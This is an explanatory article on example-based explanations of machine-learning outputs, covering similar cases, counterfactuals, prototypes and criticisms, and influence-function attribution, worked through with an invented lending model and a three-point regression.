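# Explaining AI outputs by example: similar cases, influential training data and counterfactuals

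## What an example-based explanation is

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by showing the user another case to compare with the one at hand. A doctor whose software predicts that a patient will die of pneumonia might see the record of an earlier patient with similar symptoms. An applicant whom a bank has turned down might see that the same application with a smaller debt would have been approved. Other kinds of explanation use rules, or scores that rank the features of the input by importance.

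*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the appeal of example-based explanations to psychology, because people learn concepts from examples and use them to explain things or win arguments. The main difficulty is determining whether an example that makes sense to a person also shows why the model gave its output.

### A lender and its model

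A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as a diagnosis, a price or a decision. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training examples, which are past cases whose right answers somebody has recorded. The query is the input whose output the user wants explained.

An invented lender records an income, a debt and an age in each loan file. Its model computes a score, income minus twice the debt, with both amounts in units of 10,000 euros. It approves the loan if the score is above zero and refuses it otherwise. Age has no effect. The query is a 30-year-old applicant who earns 40,000 euros and owes 25,000. The score is 4 − 2 × 2.5 = −1, so the model refuses the loan. The training examples are six people who borrowed before the lender had a model.

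| Applicant | Income (euros) | Debt (euros) | Age | Score | Model's decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 40,000 | 25,000 | 30 | −1 | refuse | not known |
| A | 40,000 | 15,000 | 30 | +1 | approve | repaid |
| B | 30,000 | 20,000 | 60 | −1 | refuse | defaulted |
| C | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60 | −1 | refuse | defaulted |
| D | 60,000 | 25,000 | 30 | +1 | approve | repaid |
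| E | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30 | −3 | refuse | defaulted |
| F | 60,000 | 10,000 | 50 | +4 | approve | repaid |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's decision flips. For this lender, it includes every applicant whose income is exactly double their debt. On a chart of income against debt, the boundary is a straight line, and the query lies just on the wrong side of it. The nearest point on the line is an income of 42,000 euros with a debt of 21,000. A model with thousands of inputs can have a boundary too folded to draw.

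Many such models are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers, each turning the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list in one of the inner layers is the input's latent representation. Two inputs that look quite different can have almost the same latent representation if the network has learned to ignore their differences. The lender's model is far simpler than a network, but its score serves the same purpose. B, C and the query differ in income and debt, and B and C are twice the query's age, yet all three score −1, so the model does not distinguish between them. A looks like the query's closest match on the raw figures, since it has the same income and age and owes 10,000 euros less, but the model approves A.

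A black-box model is one whose internal computation the user cannot see or cannot follow. Sometimes the owner keeps the computation secret, but more often it is too complex to follow. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) already applied the term to neural networks and to ensembles, which combine the answers of many models. The lender's rule fits on one line and the reader has seen it, but it is still a black box to the applicant, who is told only that the application was rejected. Because we know the rule, we can check any explanation against it.

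Most methods in this field are post-hoc, which means that they explain an already trained model separately from the computation that gave the output. The alternative is a model that is explainable by design. Poché and colleagues describe one, ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a picture with stored patches from its training images and bases its answer on the similarities. The examples ProtoPNet displays therefore contributed to its answer, while a post-hoc example may have played no part in computing the output.

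### Five kinds of example

Poché and colleagues sort examples by where they lie relative to the query and the decision boundary. Their survey covers only "natural" examples, which are real cases from the training data. Other methods invent cases.

A *similar case*, also called a factual or a nearest neighbour, is the past case closest to the query under some measure of distance. On the raw figures, the closest case is A, but the model approved A, so it is a poor explanation of a refusal. The survey describes this as a serious flaw in methods that ignore the decision boundary, because a similar case should make the decision easier to accept, and a case with the opposite decision only confuses people. By the model's score, B and C are tied as the closest cases, both at a distance of zero.

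A *counterfactual* is a case close to the query but across the boundary, so the model treats it differently. People express counterfactuals with the words "if only". Of the lender's six files, A is the closest with a different outcome, so it is the query's nearest unlike neighbour, and the explanation would be "If only you had owed 15,000 euros." A program that is allowed to invent cases can find a closer one, such as an applicant who earns 42,000 euros, owes 20,000 and scores +0.2.

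A *semi-factual* is a case that differs clearly from the query but gets the same decision, and it is expressed with "even if". Poché and colleagues define it as the case farthest from the query on which the model's decision stays the same, but they add that it should lie near the boundary and in the direction of the nearest unlike neighbour. Without that addition, and leaving age aside, the semi-factual from the lender's files would be E, the farthest refused borrower, who has the same debt as the query and half the income. It doesn't help applicants to hear that the bank would have refused them even if they had earned half as much. An invented applicant with the query's income and a debt of 21,000 euros is more useful. The score is −0.2, so the model still refuses, although the debt is 4,000 euros closer to A's. The applicant can tell from this case and A that the debt limit at their present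 income is between 15,000 and 21,000 euros; the actual limit is 20,000.

An *influential example* is a training example whose removal would noticeably change the model's output on the query. The survey's picture of the five kinds shows it as the case that bends the boundary. It may look nothing like the query. The lender's table doesn't show which of the six files is influential, because that depends on how the lender arrived at the rule and what the rule would have been with one file missing.

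A *prototype* is a case typical of a whole dataset or class. It comes from a region where cases are dense, and choosing it requires no query. Its companion, the *criticism*, is a case that the chosen prototypes represent badly. Six files are too few to form dense regions, but a bank with 60,000 could pick out a typical repaid loan as a prototype and a repaid loan that resembles none of the typical ones as a criticism.

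These kinds of example differ greatly in how closely they are tied to the model. An influential example depends on how the model was trained, and a counterfactual or semi-factual depends on the model's decisions. A similar case depends on the model only if the distance measure used to find it does. Poché and colleagues note that most methods choose prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes describe only the data.

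### Case-based reasoning and the first explanations of other models

Computer scientists used past cases to solve problems well before anyone thought of using them to explain neural networks. The method, called case-based reasoning, is to find an old problem similar to the new one and reuse what worked. The standard account, Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), describes a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the new experience for next time. One of their illustrations is a credit decision, in which a financial consultant recalls a company that was once in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. They trace the approach to Roger Schank's theory of memory and to CYRUS, a program that Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group at Yale in the early 1980s to answer questions about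 the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

In a system of this kind, the explanation takes no extra work, because the program got its answer from a past case and can show the user that case. A trained neural network computes its answer from its weights without looking up a past case, so it has no source case to show.

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using similar training cases to explain models that don't reason from cases. Their method uses the trained model, whether a neural network or a decision tree, to measure how similar each training case is to the one being explained. They intended it for medicine. According to Keane and Kenny's history of such systems, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019), the network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the method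 looked for earlier patients whose latent representations were closest to the current patient's. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results on how well this worked and reported no trial with users.

Around the same time, a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology was pairing neural networks with case-based systems that used the same training data. Keane and Kenny call such a pair a twin system. The network makes the prediction, and the case-based system retrieves past cases to explain it. A description of what the network has learned, usually a set of weights for the input features, guides the retrieval.

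Nugent and Cunningham extended the idea to any black-box model whose training data is still available. Their program runs slightly altered versions of the query through the model and uses the outputs to estimate which features matter for cases near the query. It then searches the training data for similar cases, giving more weight to the features that matter more. They tried it on a network that predicts blood alcohol concentration. For a man of 79 kilograms who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The program retrieved a man of 70 kilograms who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21, and added a short explanation that the longer time and the smaller amount both lower the level. When the query was someone who had drunk nothing, the program correctly listed the amount as the only feature that mattered.

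They argue that past cases explain a black box better than a set of readable rules that imitates it. Rules must become complicated to imitate a complicated model closely, so simple rules imitate it badly. They cite a finding by Pedro Domingos that a readable substitute for an ensemble kept only 60% of the improvement the ensemble had brought. A past case is equally easy to read however complex the model is. It is also a fact, so a suspicious user has less reason to doubt it than an abstract rule.

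Nugent and Cunningham are surely right about readability, but their argument about fidelity proves less than it seems to. One can run a set of rules on new inputs and count how often it disagrees with the model, but a single past case makes no predictions that could disagree. They also rely heavily on the word "convincing", and for the blood-alcohol examples they made that judgement themselves. Earlier work from the same group had found that people considered cases more convincing than rules in some domains, but such evidence was scarce. Among all the papers they examined, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five that adequately tested whether cases made a model easier for users to interpret.

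### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing without being correct about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. (Writers on counterfactuals, including Poché and colleagues, also call an example plausible when it is realistic, which is a different property.) Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, because the judge would be basing a legal decision on reasoning the model never used.

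Jacovi and Goldberg reject judging an explanation by whether it helps people, because it can help without reflecting how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier reached its output. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce the same benefit.

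The same thing can happen with examples from the lender's files. Suppose a loan officer, unsure about the refusal, sees borrower E, who is also 30, also owes 25,000 euros, and defaulted. The close match makes the refusal look sensible. The officer might well conclude that the model refuses 30-year-olds with debts of that size, but it approves D, who has the same age and debt. Now suppose the officer sees B and C instead, the two borrowers the model scores exactly as it scores the applicant. They are twice the applicant's age and neither income matches, so the officer might reasonably think the software had pulled the wrong files. Even an officer who accepted them would not learn from them that the model counts debt double.

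All three borrowers did default, though, which is evidence about whether lending to the applicant is wise, but not about how the model reached its decision. An officer who only has to decide whether to accept the refusal may need nothing more, but an applicant who wants to contest it, or an engineer who suspects that the model penalises age, needs to know what the model did. Keane and Kenny take up a similar distinction from early work on case-based reasoning, between transparency, which concerns how a system reached its answer, and justification, which concerns why the answer is a good one. An example can help a user appraise an output, and so justify it, without showing how the model computed it. The central question about every kind of example is how far it both justifies the output and shows how the model produced it.

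Faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies what it explains. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Even that is hard to measure, and users cannot judge it by eye, since a user who understood the model would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can give inconsistent results across tasks and models.

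## Finding similar and typical past cases

To find similar cases, a program turns the query and every training example into lists of numbers, computes the distance from the query to each example, and shows the user the k nearest examples, where k is a small number such as one or three. Computer scientists call this a k-nearest-neighbour search. The program can also use it to make predictions, by choosing the most common answer among the k nearest cases.

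Xplique, an off-the-shelf software library of explanation methods, follows the same order. In its *API* documentation, the first step is called a projection, and the programmer chooses it separately from the distance and k. Xplique's developers warn that a search without a projection, which compares the raw inputs, explains the dataset rather than the model.

### Four ways to measure distance

The simplest distance compares the raw features. If the query q and a past case x each have n features, the distance is

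d(q, x) = √[(x₁ − q₁)² + … + (xₙ − qₙ)²]

Straight-line distance can be computed from the training data alone, so a bank could use it to find similar cases before it had a model. Poché and colleagues, citing Hanawa and colleagues' tests of distance measures, say that such a search analyses the data and that people learn little from it about the model's inner workings. The ranking of cases can also change with the units. If the bank records age in years instead of decades, an age gap counts ten times as much.

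A second distance uses the same formula but applies it to the latent representation in the last hidden layer, which is the final list of numbers a network computes before its output:

d(q, x) = ‖h(q) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list for case x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Caruana and colleagues compared pneumonia patients this way. Some later researchers instead use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths. Both require access to the network's inner layers, which outsiders rarely have.

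The weakness of this distance is that it counts every number in the hidden layer equally, while the network's last step does not. Suppose the lender runs its rule as a network whose last hidden layer holds income, debt and age. The distance would then be the raw distance again, and would count age even though the output ignores it. If the hidden layer instead held only the finished score, B and C would be at distance zero from the query. The search would retrieve different borrowers for the two networks even though they make identical decisions.

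A third option is to keep the input features but weight them by how much the model relies on each:

d(q, x) = √[(w₁(x₁ − q₁))² + … + (wₙ(xₙ − qₙ))²]

The Korean group that built the first twin systems tried several sources for the weights w. One, which it called sensitivity, measures how far the network's prediction moves, on average, when a feature is set to zero in each training example. Anyone who has the training data and can run the model on altered inputs can compute it. Keane and Kenny report that sensitivity was among the group's best measures, though the ranking varied with the dataset.

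Sensitivity gives global weights, the same for every query. Nugent and Cunningham's program estimates local weights, afresh around each query, and this also takes only the model's outputs. The Korean group found a marked improvement with local weights, as one would expect, since a feature can matter for some cases and not for others. But it trained a network specially to produce the weights, so its method cannot explain an existing model. In later tests, local weights from LIME, a popular tool that works much like Nugent and Cunningham's program, were not appreciably better than the popular global ones.

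The fourth distance comes from Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, the experimental companion to their history of the field. They compare cases by what each feature contributed to the output. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the contribution of feature i is

cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ

and the distance between two cases is the distance between their lists of contributions:

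d(q, x) = ‖c(q) − c(x)‖

They call the method COLE, for Contributions Oriented Local Explanations. They reason that the contributions are closer to the model's final logic than the features or the weights alone, because the contributions are what the model adds up.

For a linear model, COLE gives the same distances as the third formula with the model's own weights. In a neural network the two differ, because a feature's effect on the output changes from one input to the next. Kenny and Keane therefore use saliency methods to calculate the contributions. These methods trace an output back through the network and assign each input feature a share of it. They tried layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. A later version for image networks, COLE-HP, multiplies each number in the latent representation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. All of these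 methods need access to the network's weights to calculate contributions for both the training examples and the query. Poché and colleagues point out that COLE could use any other saliency method, but that other researchers doubt whether saliency methods capture a network's internal process, a doubt that also applies to COLE.

### Which borrower explains the refusal

The distance measures rank the lender's files differently. The table gives the distance from the query to each borrower, with money in units of 10,000 euros and age in decades. Only the order within a column matters, since the columns use different scales.

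| Applicant | Model's decision | Raw features | Sensitivity weights | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | 1.00 | 4.17 | 2.00 |
| B | refuse | 3.20 | 4.81 | 1.41 |
| C | refuse | 3.20 | 4.81 | 1.41 |
| D | approve | 2.00 | 8.67 | 2.00 |
| E | refuse | 2.00 | 8.67 | 2.00 |
| F | approve | 3.20 | 10.69 | 3.61 |

On raw features the nearest case is still A, an approved borrower and therefore a poor explanation of a refusal. On contributions, the query becomes (4, −5, 0), where the entries are its income, its debt times −2, and zero for age. B becomes (3, −4, 0), at a distance of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and C, at (5, −6, 0), is equally far away in the opposite direction. A's distance rises to 2.00 because the model gives debt double weight. The program now shows B and C, both refused, and their thirty-year age difference from the applicant no longer affects the distance.

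The sensitivity weights fail because they measure how much a feature matters to the model overall, while a search for neighbours needs weights that reflect how much a difference in that feature matters. Setting income to zero moves the score by the borrower's income, on average 4.33. Setting debt to zero moves it by twice the debt, on average 4.17, and setting age to zero does nothing. The method therefore correctly discards age, but it weights income and debt almost equally, although a euro of debt counts twice as much as a euro of income. This happens because these six people's incomes are about twice their debts on average. With these weights, A is again the nearest neighbour.

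Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, contrast COLE with methods that compare the raw activity of a network's neurons. They write that using contributions retrieves cases that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons. This is only a tendency, because the same class is guaranteed only for cases close enough to the query. The lender's score is the sum of the contributions, so two borrowers' scores can differ by at most √2 times the distance between their contributions. The query's score is one point below zero, so the model must refuse any borrower within 0.71 of the query. B and C lie outside that range, and the model happens to refuse them as well. But a program asked for three cases would have to choose the third from A, D and E, which are all at a distance of 2.00, and the model approves two of those.

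Kenny and Keane tested seven weighting methods by counting how often the vote of the nearest neighbours matched the network's own prediction, and COLE did best. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (explainable AI), report that COLE's DeepLIFT version did best for both traditional networks and the convolutional networks that process images. Agreement is a reasonable minimum, since a twin that kept giving different answers could hardly explain the network. It is weaker evidence about reasons, because two systems can reach the same answer from different features. In 2019 Kenny and Keane placed twin systems much closer to justification than to transparency, which fits the test better than the claim by Keane and colleagues two years later that the better match is credible evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision-making.

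*Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2025) gives each training example a weight, so that multiplying each label by its weight and adding the results gives the prediction. This is easy for a nearest-neighbour model. With k = 3, the three nearest cases each get a weight of one third and the rest get zero. The paper contributes a technique for deep networks, which do not compute predictions by averaging past labels. But the sum alone does not determine which examples matter. With six borrowers, there are six unknown weights and only one equation, so countless sets of weights give the right total, and the explanation depends on how the method chooses among them.

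### Showing only cases with the same decision

A program can more simply avoid returning neighbours from a different class by searching only among cases in the class that the model predicted. The search then never returns an approved borrower to explain a refusal, however similar the two cases are. With this filter, the raw-feature search skips A and returns E.

The filter also hides evidence against the output. On raw features, the three borrowers nearest to the applicant are A, D and E, and two of them repaid. That might lead a loan officer to review the refusal, but the officer sees only E. If the model had approved the applicant, the same program would have returned A, which is half as far from the applicant as E. The program can find a supporting case for either decision, so finding one isn't evidence that the decision is right.

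Kenny and Keane's agreement test would not detect the problem. If the program first removes every case outside the class the model predicted, the neighbours' vote will always match the model's output, even if the program then picks the neighbours at random.

The cases the officer sees also depend on whether the program filters by the model's decisions or by what actually happened. Suppose B had repaid, but the model still refuses people like B. A filter on the model's decisions would keep B, and the officer would see that someone the model turns down had repaid. A filter on what happened would remove B and leave only the defaults. Showing the nearest unlike neighbour alongside the supporting case would restore some of the lost evidence.

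Supporting cases do less harm when the user can see the right answer. Keane and Kenny describe a handwritten 6 that a network classified as 0. The nearest training images were labelled 0 but looked like 6s, so a person could recognise the error and make a good guess at its cause. Confirming the guess would require retraining the network without those images. Users can't check loan predictions this way, because nobody can tell by looking at an application whether the applicant will repay.

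### Choosing prototypes and criticisms

A prototype represents many cases, so the program chooses a set of prototypes that covers the data instead of ranking cases by their distance from a query. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey complex data, because people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both prototypes and the cases they represent poorly.

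It starts from a similarity function s(x, y), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. From this it computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a measure of how differently two sets of points are distributed. For n data points x and m prototypes z, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), a study that used MMD-critic to find typical images of a class, gives the square of the measure as

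MMD² = (1/n²) Σ s(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ s(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ s(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity within the data, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. In a talk on the method, Jitkrittum (2017) calls these last two terms relevancy and redundancy. The best set of prototypes maximises relevancy minus redundancy.

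Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long, so MMD-critic builds the set greedily. At each step it adds the point that most improves the current set, stopping when it has as many prototypes as the user requested.

Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 9, illustrate the calculation. The similarity of two points here is exp(−distance), which is 0.37 for points one unit apart and almost 0 for points seven units apart. A single prototype has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the redundancy is the same for all four candidates and the first choice depends only on average similarity to the data. The averages are 0.376 for the point at 0, 0.434 for 1, 0.376 for 2 and 0.250 for 9, so the first prototype is the point at 1, in the middle of the cluster.

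To find criticisms, the method computes the witness function for each remaining point. This is the point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A value far from zero, in either direction, marks a place that the prototypes represent badly. For 0 and 2 the value is 0.008, because the prototype is right beside them. For 9 it is 0.250, so 9 is the criticism. When the user wants several criticisms, an extra term favours ones that differ from each other.

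If the user asks for two prototypes, though, the second is point 9. Relevancy minus redundancy is 0.184 for points 1 and 9, compared with 0.126 for point 1 and either of its neighbours, because a second prototype from the same cluster would mostly repeat the first. Whether point 9 is labelled an exception or a typical case therefore depends on how many prototypes the user asks for.

Greedy selection can miss the best set. Under certain conditions it always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value, but the conditions Jitkrittum lists are strict. One of them caps the similarity between different points at 1/85 of a point's similarity to itself when there are four points, and at roughly one billionth when there are a thousand. The points 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.37, which is far over the limit. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and in this example none of the six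 possible pairs beats 1 and 9.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends the method by giving each prototype a nonnegative weight that expresses its importance. At each step, it picks the point whose average similarity to the data most exceeds what the weighted prototypes already account for, then recalculates all the weights. On the four points, it also selects 1 and then 9, but gives them weights of 0.43 and 0.25, which shows that 9 represents less of the data. A slower variant, ProtoGreedy, calculates the full gain from every candidate before choosing one. The two methods' results were virtually indistinguishable in the paper's experiments.

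ProtoDash can also select prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A lender could use it to find the past borrowers who best represent this year's applicants. Running it on each class separately gives typical cases for each outcome. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) runs it this way to shrink training sets.

None of these calculations used a model's output, so *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method, which analyses only how the data are distributed. The lender's typical repaid loan would stay the same even if the lender replaced its rule with one that refused everybody over 50.

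The similarity function used to compare cases can itself depend on a model. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues selected prototypes and criticisms for photographs of two dog breeds, using an image network to represent each photograph as 2,048 numbers. The criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. These are exceptions in that network's representation of the photographs, and another network might have produced different ones. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) instead takes the similarities from the model it explains, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Two cases count as close when the trees tend to group them together. The criticisms it found scored higher than its prototypes on a measure of how unusual a case is, particularly on datasets about diabetes, blood alcohol and German credit. This confirms that the method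 separates typical cases from unusual ones by the forest's own measure, but a user would still have to work out which features led the trees to group them.

The evidence that prototypes and criticisms help people is thin. Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study in which four men assigned a new animal photograph to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox, after seeing examples of each group. Jitkrittum's slides reproduce the results:

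| Examples shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance, because there were so few participants and the standard deviations were between 20 and 41 percentage points. Jitkrittum also remarked on the number of participants. The task measured how well people understood the groups of animals, and participants did not have to predict or judge what a model would do.

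### Large datasets, empty regions and unclear resemblances

A plain search compares the query with every training example. For a million images represented by 2,048 numbers each, a query requires about two billion squared differences. Poché and colleagues note that faster search techniques exist, and a program can compute the training examples' representations once and store them. Nugent and Cunningham's local weights are harder to speed up, because each query requires a new batch of altered inputs. Prototype selection can also require a lot of computation, since a bank with 60,000 files would need the similarity of 1.8 billion pairs to compute MMD in full.

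A search always returns a nearest case, even if that case is very different from the query. Faster searching does not help when there are few training examples near the query. Suppose a 30-year-old who earns 200,000 euros and owes 90,000 applies to the lender. The score is 20 − 18 = +2, so the model approves. The nearest borrower on raw features is D, who earns 60,000 and owes 25,000, at a distance of 15.4, compared with 1.00 between A and the first applicant. If the program shows D without the distance, the loan officer cannot tell that this match is much worse. Filtering by class makes the problem worse for rare outcomes because it leaves fewer cases to choose from.

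Even a close case may puzzle a viewer. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer may think they match because of their colour while the model uses their shape. A loan officer puzzled by B and C has the same problem, because the loan file has no column for the score they share with the applicant.

One remedy is to mark what makes the cases similar. For images, Keane and Kenny suggest highlighting the region that contributed most to the classification. In their example, a network correctly recognises a 4, and the highlight falls on the gap at the top, where a connecting line might have turned the digit into a 9. For records with 30 or more features, they propose showing only the five most predictive. Both methods add a feature-based explanation to the example, so the user has to trust the feature scores as well as the retrieved case.

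Another remedy is to choose neighbours that represent their class well and that a non-expert can make sense of. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) proposes this because non-experts had difficulty with COLE-HP's neighbours in unfamiliar domains, especially when the model was wrong. Such neighbours may well make the output easier to judge, but a case can represent its class clearly without being the one that the model treats most like the query.

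## Finding the training examples that shaped an output

A similar case may have had no effect on the model. B and C match the refused applicant under the lender's own rule, but the lender might have arrived at that rule without seeing them. Training-data attribution scores training examples by their effect on an output. The starting question is how the output would change if someone retrained the model without a given example.

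The direct way to measure how a training example shaped an output is to delete the example, retrain the model, and compare the two outputs. This is called leave-one-out retraining. A bank that trained its model on 60,000 files would have to retrain it 60,000 times to rank them all. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a faster method from statistics into machine learning. The influence function estimates, without retraining, how deleting an example would change the output.

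### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that measures how wrong the model is on example z. For n examples the average is

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead of R(θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as deleting z from the training data.

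How far the weights move depends on two quantities from calculus. The gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of how those slopes change as the weights move, so it describes how sharply the loss curves. The same small change to the loss moves its lowest point much farther when the curve around that point is shallow than when it is steep.

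At the lowest point every slope is zero. Before the change, then, ∇R(θ) = 0. Afterwards, if the weights have moved by Δ, the slopes of the new total must be zero as well. For a small move, the slopes of R change by about HΔ, and the extra weight on z adds ε∇L(z, θ), so

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Putting in ε = −1/n gives the estimated change in the weights after deleting z. Multiplying by the gradient of the model's output on the query, ∇f(q), turns this into a change in the output:

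change in output ≈ (1/n) ∇f(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Koh and Liang usually track the query's loss instead of the model's output. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a training example is helpful if giving it more weight lowers that loss, and harmful if doing so raises it.

The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached its single lowest point. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang therefore add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the calculation possible where the loss is flat or curves downwards. The Hessian also has a trillion entries for a model with a million weights, so they avoid building it and compute only its product with a list of numbers. They solve for the part that depends on the query once and reuse it for every training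 example. A later technique, EK-FAC, approximates the curvature layer by layer.

### A line through three points

A model with a single weight shows what the estimate gets right and wrong. Fit y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The best slope is

θ = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 = 1.643

and the prediction at x = 2 is 3.29. Without the third point the slope is 5/5 = 1.0 and the prediction is 2.0, so the true effect of deleting it is a fall of 1.29.

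The influence estimate uses half the squared error as the loss. The line passes 1.071 below the third point, so the gradient there is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3. The estimated change in slope is therefore (1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.23. This lowers the prediction at x = 2 by 0.46, only about a third of the true fall.

The gap comes from the point's leverage, which is its share of the total curvature (9/14, or 64%). The influence function uses the curvature of all three points, which is 14, but only 5 is left after the deletion, so the remaining data constrain the slope much less than the estimate assumes. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 9/14 corrects for this exactly, since 0.46 ÷ (5/14) = 1.29.

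The leverage is this high only because there are three points. With thousands of examples and few weights, most examples have a leverage close to zero, so the estimate is closer to the result of retraining. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for a simple classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits.

Identifying an influential example can also help a user find errors in the data. Suppose somebody had typed 6 where the third record should say 3, so that the correct prediction at x = 2 would be 2.0. A user who learned that the output depended so heavily on that one odd record would know to check it.

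### Influential examples that look nothing like the query

The second training point has the same input as the query, x = 2, so any similarity search would return it first. Deleting it raises the prediction by 0.51, a much smaller change than deleting the third point causes. Influence depends on resemblance, but also on how badly the model fits an example and how tightly the other examples constrain the weights.

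Koh and Liang show both factors in a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. An image has more influence if it has a high training loss, meaning the model fits it poorly, or if it pulls the weights in a direction where the rest of the data vary little. When they left the Hessian out of the formula, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model recognise a new 7. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the new 7.

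They then compared two models that distinguish dogs from fish, each trained on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. One was a support vector machine that compares raw pixels, and its influential images were those whose pixels were closest to the query's. The other was a deep image network with only its last layer retrained. For one picture of a clownfish, some of its most helpful training images were dogs, even though the network represented them very differently from the query. These images presumably helped by teaching the model what to count as a dog, which moved the boundary between the classes so that the clownfish fell more clearly on the fish side. A user shown a dog as the reason for the answer "fish" would probably think it was a mistake.

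An influential training image can also look ordinary. Koh and Liang took 591 test images that the same network had classified correctly and, for each one, altered a separate training image too slightly for people to notice. This reversed the network's answer on 335 of the test images.

In other cases the influential examples are easy to interpret. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from a dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misjudged many children. The cause was hard to find from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. However, in the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most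 influential patient. An engineer could see from this that the model was generalising from four cases.

### What other scores approximate

*TracIn* (Pruthi et al., 2020) uses models saved at several points during training. For each saved model, it takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, then multiplies the result by the size of the training step. The sum of these values approximates how much the training steps taken on that example lowered the query's loss. TracIn doesn't require a Hessian, but it can only be used if the intermediate models were saved.

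*Representer points* (Yeh and colleagues, 2018) express the output as a sum with one term per training example. In a network, this works for the last layer, and each term combines the example's similarity to the query with how strongly the example still pulls on the weights. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses a version for linear regression in which each term is a coefficient times the recorded answer. For the three-point line at x = 2, the coefficient for a training example with input xᵢ is 2xᵢ/14.

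*Datamodels* predict the output from which examples are in the training set. Researchers train many models on random subsets, record each model's output on the query, and fit a linear formula with one coefficient per example. This is accurate but takes a lot of compute. *TRAK* approximates the result with only a few models. It treats each trained network as if its output were linear in the weights, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages across the models.

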